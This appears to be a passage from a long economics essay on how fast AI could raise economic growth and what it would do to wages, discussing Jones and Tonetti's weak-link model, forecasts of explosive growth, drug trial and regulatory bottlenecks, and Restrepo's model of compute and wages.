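Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at the task faster than a worker would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that more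 workers and capital don't explain). Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but slower improvement in the other two-thirds would have held the economy back.

The 87% figure is uncertain. It depends on σ, and drops to 57% when σ is 0.1. A bigger problem is that it depends on ChatGPT's dates. If machines had taken over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost all of the productivity growth could have come from other sources. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check whether the AI's answers are consistent, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

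ChatGPT also had to choose tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. Such a list for carmaking includes painting the body but not debugging the car's software. Jones and Tonetti treat most progress as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for instance, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it doesn't fit entirely new products very well.

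### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, which leads to more ideas. They call this loop a flywheel. They model it at two speeds, each with three possibilities for the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3%, or people's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

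At the slower speed, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. Growth starts at 2.0% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, average income is 13% higher than it would have been without acceleration. Whether people keep 3% of the tasks for ever makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. It eventually matters a great deal, because an economy that always needs people for some tasks ends up growing at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

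At the faster speed, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when average income is 2.4 times what the old trend would have given. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In reality, something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of energy or land, would have to slow growth before then.

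The simulation begins in 2020 and assumes that the break with the past has already happened. If the break comes several years later, these dates probably move later by about as much. The numbers are also still changing. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth at the faster speed reaches 13% by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the flywheel as a single number, Φ. It is approximately

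Φ = (ℓ + x/(1 − σ)) / g,

where ℓ is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating without limit. For private business, ℓ is 0.5%, x is 1.7% and g is 3%, which makes Φ just under 1. For the computer industry, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2.

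The slower future is therefore very close to the boundary. Changing only σ in the formula, from 0.3 to 0.5, raises Φ to 1.3. The January draft used 0.5, and growth eventually exploded when people's share of the tasks shrank towards zero. With σ at 0.3, growth in the same case settles at 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. The model is a poor guide to the long-run outcome, but its forecast for the next few decades is steadier. The January draft put average income in 2060 at 19% above the old trend, fairly close to the 13% in March.

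Kling (2026), in *ai links 8212026*, quotes a passage in which Jones describes the perspective in the published essay as "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong in many ways. In the May slides, Jones expects the effects of AI to be large even if they come slowly, with AI changing the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones's example of a slow arrival is self-driving cars, which took more than twenty years to arrive after their first convincing demonstrations.

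GDP also doesn't measure everything people would gain. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life might matter more than anything AI does for economic growth. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to measured output, since most patients have retired, but most families would consider it a large gain. Weak links matter for health too, but a drug that works helps the people who take it even if nursing and construction never improve.

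### Would people work on the weak links?

Coey criticised the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026). Coey thinks the draft's model is a very reasonable way to measure past automation, but says that nothing about it is specific to AI and that it probably won't change optimists' minds.

One of Coey's criticisms is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. In reality, companies would try hard to improve the tasks that limit total output, because those improvements would be the most profitable. The weak-link formula supports this. At the start of the ten-task example, doubling the amount of one task raises total output by less than 4%, but once AI has taken over the other nine, doubling the last one doubles total output.

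Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation and data gives a similar result without assuming that anyone directs research. When tasks are hard to replace with one another, investors put more capital into the tasks that machines still do poorly, because those are scarce. Machines then improve at those tasks quickly enough for automation to outweigh Baumol's cost disease, so machines' share of income rises even as their work gets cheaper.

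Incentives don't guarantee success, though. Nursing and building work have been expensive for decades, even though automating them would have made someone extremely rich. Their cost may even be a sign that people have tried and failed. Coey's argument is much stronger if AI also makes the attempts more likely to succeed, as Coey claims. Jones and Tonetti base their numbers for how research turns effort into new ideas on the past, but AI may change those numbers by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The faster simulation they added later in March partly meets this objection because machines improve much more quickly in it, but the improvement still isn't directed at the weakest links.

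Coey would also add digital workers to the model. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a task uses ordinary capital or human labour, and the supply of human labour grows slowly. The number of digital workers would grow as fast as people invest in them. Like the freed workers in the ten-task example, they could move to whichever task was short of workers, but with no limit on how many could move. This would make a large difference to tasks like managing projects or designing drugs, but it wouldn't help with physical tasks like turning a patient in bed.

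The last of Coey's criticisms might matter most in the near future. In the model, either machines or people do all of a given task, so better machines don't make people more productive at the tasks they keep. In real work, machines also help people do their tasks. With a hoist, for example, one nurse can lift a patient who used to need two. If AI made people twice as productive at every task they still did, output in the ten-task economy would double even after AI had taken over the other nine. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

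### If the weak links no longer need people

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepted the basic framework but predicted a growth rate of 30% or more in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Nearly all of the disagreement is about robots. The post predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower future implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later.

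Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that people may keep for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. People might still look after dementia patients or play professional sports, but if so, the economy could grow quickly without machines doing that work.

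The post's main argument is that the historical trend no longer applies. For a century, firms have automated about 2% of the remaining tasks a year, mostly by building a different machine for each one. About a decade ago, AI developers began to build systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. The effects wouldn't show up yet in Jones and Tonetti's figures, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry. This is a good reason to distrust the slower simulation, because a trend made up of separate inventions is a poor guide to what happens when one invention can do many tasks. The central idea behind specialising a general AI is also that one invention can do many tasks.

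The forecast for robots is weaker. Bayesian Investor notes how quickly AI has improved on benchmarks of cognitive work, including METR's time horizons, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical tasks. It may, but progress on software tasks doesn't show that robots will follow within four years. The post also argues that robots can already learn well enough and now mostly need more data, more compute and ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that's right and a robot can do a nurse's work by 2030, manufacturers would still have to build very large numbers of them, since a single hospital may employ a thousand nurses.

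Bayesian Investor goes slightly too far in saying that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If energy were the scarce input, σ would still determine how much its scarcity held back everything else, but the weak link could improve at a different rate. Over the long run, an economy with σ below 1 can't grow much faster than its slowest-growing essential input. If that input is human labour, the limit is very low, because people get better at their tasks by perhaps 0.5% a year. If it is electricity, the limit depends on how fast people and machines can build power stations and learn to use less power.

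Growth of 30% a year would double the economy about every two years and eight months. Everything essential would have to grow that fast too or become less necessary. Power stations, mines and robot factories have never expanded so quickly across a whole economy, but machines can be added faster than human workers. A factory that can build one robot can build another the same day, while a nurse takes about twenty years to raise and train.

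## Could AI remove the remaining bottlenecks, and how fast would the economy then grow?

An AI that can do any task can also work on whichever tasks are holding up the rest. If a hospital is short of nurses, engineers can use the AI to design a robot that turns patients in bed, and if the robot factory is short of electricity, they can use it to design a better power station. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the scarcest tasks because that is most profitable. A general AI could also help with its own adoption, which earlier inventions could not. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, partly because engineers had to redesign the buildings and machines around them. A general AI could do much of the redesign needed to put it to use.

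This is a good reply to the weak-link argument wherever more thinking would help. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more ideas, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei thinks five things limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first, and AI to find ways around most of them later, for example by developing a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

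### Ideas, experiments, materials and energy

Mathematics is close to pure thought, which helps explain why AI could settle so many conjectures in 2026. Software is similar. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that almost every stage of making software, including testing, happens on a computer, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. New drugs and chips, however, need physical tests.

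AI can speed up physical experiments by running many at once, but this doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Ten month-long experiments in sequence take ten months however clever the scientist is, though a cleverer scientist might need only four of them. In some fields, the data don't exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so the most useful thing an AI could do for them might be to help build a bigger accelerator.

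Making things also takes knowledge that nobody has written down. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives the example of Ford's Model T factories. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited them because no blueprint contained the routines and daily fixes that made them work. Frey doubts that companies could capture such knowledge with cameras and microphones, since workers might not cooperate and European privacy law would get in the way. A robot working in the factory could learn some of it as a new employee does, but only as fast as the factory runs.

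Energy and raw materials seem less likely to stop growth soon. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight. In their model, growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs in fixed supply. Today those inputs include labour and their share is about 67%, so technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5%. If machines did all the work and only land were fixed, with a share of 5%, the same progress would produce growth of 20%.

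That result depends on land's share staying at 5%. If people can't easily do without a resource, its share rises as everything else becomes abundant, and it eventually limits growth much as labour does now. A factory also can't use sunlight until somebody has built the solar panels and cables. An AI can shorten the design work, but concrete still takes time to set, and local residents may object to the construction.

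### How much faster could research go?

An economist at Northwestern University has tried to put numbers on Amodei's question. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. (The Jones who wrote about weak links is Charles Jones of Stanford.) Suppose AI makes tasks that now use a share s of the research budget infinitely productive, and the laboratory moves the money to the remaining tasks. Research then speeds up by a factor of

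(1/(1 − s))².

An earlier study he co-wrote examined how strong bottlenecks are across fields of science and technology. At the strength it found in the median field, the exponent is 2. The study measured what happens when the people on a team vary, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

Equipment, buildings and materials make up about a third of research spending. Making all of these inputs infinitely productive would speed research up by a factor of only 2.25. But much of the money goes on things like telescopes and electricity, which AI can't replace. If AI made only half of the inputs infinitely productive, the factor would fall to 1.44. Benjamin Jones points to economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

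The gains are far larger if AI also takes over researchers' work. If it did a quarter of that work infinitely well, on top of improving all the equipment, research could go up to 4 times as fast, and if it did 90%, up to 225 times as fast. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over tasks that now use about 68% of the research budget. The share of the work AI can do therefore matters more than how well AI does it.

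Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. This conflicts with the formula less than it seems to, because he imagines an AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and telling people or laboratory robots how to carry them out. The disagreement is about how much of the work in biology is the experiment itself. Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on money. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

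CRISPR is good evidence that thinking was sometimes the bottleneck. But it is easy to pick out in hindsight, and nobody has a list of the ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s and led nowhere. An AI would have to test many of those too. Amodei himself is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and too many things would have to go right the first time.

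Faster research in one field doesn't make the whole economy grow at the same rate, because slower fields hold growth back a second time. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. He also points out that a much smaller increase in growth would still make people far richer over time. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times as rich after 150 years, while growth of 2.6% makes them nearly 50 times as rich.

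### A new drug

In data from 2011 to 2020, a successful drug took about 10.5 years to get from the start of its first trial to approval, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Phase I, which mainly tests whether the drug is safe, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which tests for signs that it works, took 3.6 years, and phase III, which compares it with existing treatment in many more patients, took 3.3. Regulators then needed 1.3 years to review the results. Before the first trial, researchers have to find the drug and test it on cells and animals. The table's figure for this earlier work, five years, is an assumption.

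| | Discovery and laboratory tests | Trials | Review | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 15.5 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| Instant discovery, trials three years shorter | 0 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Instant discovery, trials as short as adagrasib's | 0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Even if an AI could find a drug instantly, patients would still wait ten and a half years for it. Trials can be shorter, though. Regulators sometimes grant accelerated approval based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, and drugs that receive it get through their trials about three years sooner. Adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, took only 2.9 years.

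Adagrasib is an exception. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, the median time for 72 drugs for rare diseases was 7.2 years. Drugs in American programmes meant to speed up development also took 7.2 years, compared with 8.2 for the rest. So special treatment by regulators usually saved about a year, though part of this difference may be because regulators chose the most promising drugs.

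Amodei thinks a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year. His main argument is that trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to detect. The statistics support him. Suppose 30% of patients with sepsis die, and a new drug lowers this to 25%. A trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. If the drug lowers the death rate to 10%, about 60 in each group are enough. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei believes they could have done it in two months.

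But a better drug isn't always quicker to test. Doctors know within weeks whether a patient has survived sepsis, whereas it could take many years to show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that studies lasted an average of 1.1 years for eye and ear drugs and 3.9 years for cancer and immune disease drugs. AI might find something in the blood that predicts Alzheimer's long before symptoms appear. Before using it to judge drugs, researchers would have to check that changing it prevents the disease, and that could require one more long study.

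AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. If discovery were instant and cheap, companies could start ten times as many trials this year, and about a decade later ten times as many drugs might reach patients each year. Companies would need far more patients to volunteer, unless the drugs worked so well that small trials were enough.

### Permission

Law and trust differ from the other bottlenecks because other people have to agree before an AI can proceed, even when the AI is right. It can collect evidence, write the application and answer every question the regulator asks, but the regulator still decides whether to approve the application.

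Utah is testing a way to let AI prescribe drugs in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

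A popular service could get through these stages in a few weeks, so the delay is small. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule. That uncertainty is acceptable for skin treatments whose dangers doctors already know. A hospital would want much more evidence before it let an AI choose drugs for sepsis. The AI can produce that evidence only by treating patients, which it needs permission to do. A staged pilot is a sensible way to solve this problem.

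A good safety record may not be enough to keep regulators from restricting an AI system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported that California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. After the ban, the company paused freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

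If passengers go back to driving themselves, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But California had a reason to consider more than average safety. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas one person ignoring a police roadblock is little evidence of how other people will drive. Frey's essay in Arab News describes a similar weakness in programs that play the board game Go. Years after a computer had beaten one of the world's best players, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the top programs by steering them into unusual positions.

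Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take regulation seriously as an obstacle to very fast growth but doubt that it would last. Governments would have to coordinate restrictions across the world and keep them up for a long time, while companies and countries had ever stronger reasons to abandon them. This argument is convincing for AI that works over the internet but less so for AI used in hospitals and on roads, because a patient in Utah gains nothing from looser rules on another continent. Local regulators could easily delay such uses by years without coordinating with other governments.

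### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is the most tempting bottleneck to target with AI, because success there would help with all the others. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if the figure meant that tasks using that share of the research budget had become free and instant, the formula above would give a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

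People disagree about whether a shortage of compute would stop the process from reinforcing itself. AI companies test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If these experiments use half of a company's research budget, an unlimited supply of free AI researchers would make its research at most four times as fast. If they use 90%, it would be at most about 1.2 times as fast.

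Others expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving itself without more chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that some AI researchers find the paper's growth model far too conservative because it leaves this out. In this view, each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more AIs doing research and more experiments. An AI might also learn as much from a small experiment as people now learn from a large one.

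The argument depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose a discovery lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if they find the next such discovery sooner than the last one, and slows down if it is so much harder that even twice as many researchers take longer. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the whole American economy, which implies that permanently doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. With a fixed supply of chips, the same doubling would have to raise the efficiency of AI software by more than 100% for progress to accelerate by itself. Software may well do better than the rest of the economy, but the estimate doesn't show that it does.

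METR found that well-defined work at Anthropic had become twice as fast in a year. This fits either view, because a doubling is well within what the formula allows even if experiments use half the budget. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

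### When machines build machines

The economy may be able to grow very fast without better research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to build another like itself, people reinvest 40% of what the machines produce, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 30% a year without any new ideas. Automating research alone may raise growth less, because people would still have to make whatever the AI invented.

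Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the whole world, and think there is about an even chance of widespread automation leading to it this century. They give a simple calculation for digital workers. If AI can replace people at work, they find that growth exceeds 30% when

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an AI that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save and invest. From estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips, they put c at roughly $15,000. Saving 20% of output is then enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

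However, c covers only computing and electricity, and a digital nurse also needs a robot body. If that brought the cost to $65,000, people would have to save about 56% of everything they produced. The calculation also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the AI can do everything the worker did. Erdil and Besiroglu in effect assume that the weak links are gone and ask how fast the economy could then grow.

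Their other main argument combines machines that build machines with AI that does research. Growth accelerates when

r + β > 1,

where r measures how strongly research effort raises productivity in the long run, and β measures how strongly output rises with the number of machines. They put r at about 0.32. Today β is only about a third, because additional machines soon run out of people to operate them, so the sum is well below 1. If AI replaced the people and only land was left in fixed supply, β could be about 0.95 and the sum nearly 1.3. This explains why economists can find the same theory consistent with two centuries of steady growth and with a future explosion.

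### Growth while some bottlenecks remain

Full automation makes fast growth fairly easy to explain, so the forecasts differ most about the years before it. Potlogea and Ho studied those years with GATE, a model of AI and growth that Epoch AI released in 2025. Weak links slowed the model's economy less than Potlogea and Ho expected. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

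GATE also has weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. At that value, by the weak-link formula, making 30% of tasks infinitely productive and moving the freed workers to other tasks would by itself multiply output by about 2.5. That is growth of 20% a year if it happens over five years, but only 3% a year if it takes thirty. So the result depends heavily on how fast AI can take over tasks in the model, and not only on weak links limiting growth less than economists thought.

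Potlogea and Ho also ran GATE with more pessimistic assumptions: workers couldn't move to other tasks, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and AI developers captured only part of the value they created. Growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks. But GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the robots needed for physical work. Its creators don't believe its numbers, and called its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that people should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Either investors were investing far too little, or they could see obstacles that the model leaves out.

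In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think it extremely unlikely that growth in rich countries will exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, although they are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. They advise people to consider how rich the world will be, then work out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

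According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the value.
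5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The five assumptions are linked, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent, which would give 17% if each were 70% likely, understates the chance that all five hold. An AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could almost certainly do most research, and firms would be keen to invest in it. The fifth assumption also seems stronger than necessary, since Trammell and Korinek get very fast growth from machines that build machines, and the GATE model produces it without any general growth in productivity. The first two assumptions are much harder to avoid. They raise the weak-link argument again, and people may also choose to spend their new wealth on the things machines can't provide.

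The economists have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. This is a rather weak test of their view, because they would win even if growth reached 14%.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, makes it easier to see where such forecasts differ. Its model multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it for those tasks, and then by how much more productive it makes the work. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of the tasks people do and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so AI does or helps with 12% of the work.

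| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The scenarios are not predictions, and the economists attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios leave several bottlenecks in place, since they assume that AI affects only cognitive work, that robotics does not advance rapidly, and that σ is 0.5. Office workers who lose their jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and in the extreme scenario 17.9% of them are unemployed in 2030. GDP in that scenario is 21% higher than without AI if data centres and other capital are hard to expand, and 43% higher if people can add as much capital as they like at the usual return.

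Faster research contributes little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect and partly because research still needs physical work. But research in the model never makes AI itself better. The economists build any such improvement into the scenarios from the start, and say their estimate of the effect of research is probably a lower bound. The model therefore can't resolve the debate about AI that improves AI.

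In August 2026, 10,980 American adults took a survey for the same paper about what they expected from AI by 2030. The median respondent thought AI would do six of eight cognitive tasks as well as a professional, but that people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3%, very close to the middle scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation. They may know a lot about how their own workplace uses AI, but nobody asked them about growth directly, so we don't know whether they would expect the economy to grow at more than twice its usual rate.

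Only the extreme scenario of the three has double-digit growth. In it, GDP is about a third higher than without AI, but nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway.

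## What happens to wages and income once machines can do every task?

If machines can do every task at least as well as people, the economy might grow very fast. But most people live on their wages, and a nurse who has to compete with a robot could end up richer or poorer than today. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about this from fairly similar models.

### Workers who save compute

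Restrepo assumes that machines can do all work, including physical work, and that compute grows without limit. As before, α is the compute a machine needs for one unit of some kind of work. If people do L units of that work and firms use an amount Q of compute for it, the total is L + Q/α units.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and it still won't become extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

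Firms eventually use machines for all bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines. As compute grew, the economy could produce more of everything else, but the number of people repairing power lines would stay about the same. Another hour of repairs would become more valuable every year, until it was worth more than the compute a machine would need to do it. This always happens eventually because α is finite. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough, so firms might leave some of it to people forever.

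This changes what a worker adds to the economy. Today computers and people make each other more productive, because a computer is worth more with somebody to use it. Once machines can expand every kind of bottleneck work on their own, a person who does some of that work only frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

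where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the additional compute that machines would need to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The economy adds people and compute together instead of multiplying them.

A worker's wage then depends on the value of the compute needed to replace them. If a machine would need five units of compute to do an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere, that person earns $20 an hour, because at any higher wage the firm would use the machine. People who do supplementary work that machines haven't taken over earn less than the value of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

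More compute raises output but leaves this wage at $20. Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H). That share is 50% when machines have as much capacity as people, 10% when machines have nine times as much, and close to zero in the long run.

The effect of better algorithms on wages depends on which tasks they improve. If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, each unit of compute produces $8, but replacing the worker takes only 2.5 units, so the wage is still $20. If AI becomes twice as efficient only at that worker's job, the wage falls by almost half, unless the worker can switch to another job.

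Restrepo also considers an economy in which wages keep growing because machines do research, and the resulting technology makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With g at 20% and β at 4, technology and wages grow by 5% a year. Output grows by 25%, so workers' share of income still falls toward zero.

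### How much compute would match all human work?

Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. At the lower figure, eight billion brains would together perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second.

| | Brain at 10¹⁶ | Brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| All human brains | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| Computers needed, relative to today | 80,000 times | 8 million times |
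| Doublings needed | about 16 | about 23 |
| Years, at the pace since 2007 | about 30 | about 40 |

The last row assumes that compute keeps doubling a little faster than every two years, as Restrepo's figures imply it has since 2007. Ten doublings after machines matched all human brains in total compute, workers' share of income would be at most 0.1%. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but that is an estimate for one brain. If it were the combined figure, computers would have overtaken humanity long ago.

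The calculation is very rough, because nobody knows whether an AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates the capacity of the world's AI computers alone at about 10²² operations per second, which would mean three fewer doublings are needed. If each of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem had needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, the higher estimate for a brain, they would have used all of that capacity. So AI seems to need far less than that for mathematics, though perhaps not for nursing.

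Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at this pace. Ordinary processors became 52% faster each year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% faster each year between 2015 and 2018. At 4% a year, 16 doublings would take almost three centuries, so people would have to build vastly more chips instead of waiting for better ones. But the chips used for AI kept improving for longer, and better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. They report that more efficient algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models.

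### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often say that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a computer can write 1,000 letters or read 10,000 scans in an hour, while a hospital clerk can write ten letters or read ten scans. The computer is better at both, but for every letter it writes, it could have read ten scans, whereas the clerk could have read only one. The hospital therefore gets the most done if the clerk writes letters.

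The clerk's ten letters save 36 seconds of computer time, which is worth $1, so the hospital gains if it pays the clerk less than $1 for them. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person can do something useful, but the wage may be too low to live on.

It also doesn't reserve any task for people. If the hospital needs more letters than its clerks can write, the computer has to write some too, and its cost then sets the price of a letter. Restrepo points out that the same happens when a very large country trades with a small one. The large country keeps making both goods, and its costs determine what the small country can charge.

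In an interview with economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel raises the further problem that firms may organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. A clerk who has to read instructions and ask questions might then delay the computer by more than 36 seconds, in which case the hospital wouldn't employ the clerk even if the clerk worked for free.

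### Higher wages or a collapse?

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without compute. A small group of workers with the usual mix of skills could move to a place without AI and produce everything as people did before. If they earned less in the AI economy than they could produce without AI, moving would raise total output. But in a competitive economy, rearranging workers can't raise total output, so their wages in the AI economy must already be at least as high. The clerk with the $1 job would do better growing food and building houses with the neighbours.

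This argument covers only the average, so a radiologist could lose most of a large salary while cleaners gain. The argument also compares full automation with no automation, and the result changes if the starting point is partial automation.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider what happens in between. In their basic model, machines and people are equally good at any task that machines can do, and machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. One of their examples has ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Their formulas give the following results, with output and wages set to 1 when machines can do nothing:

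| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

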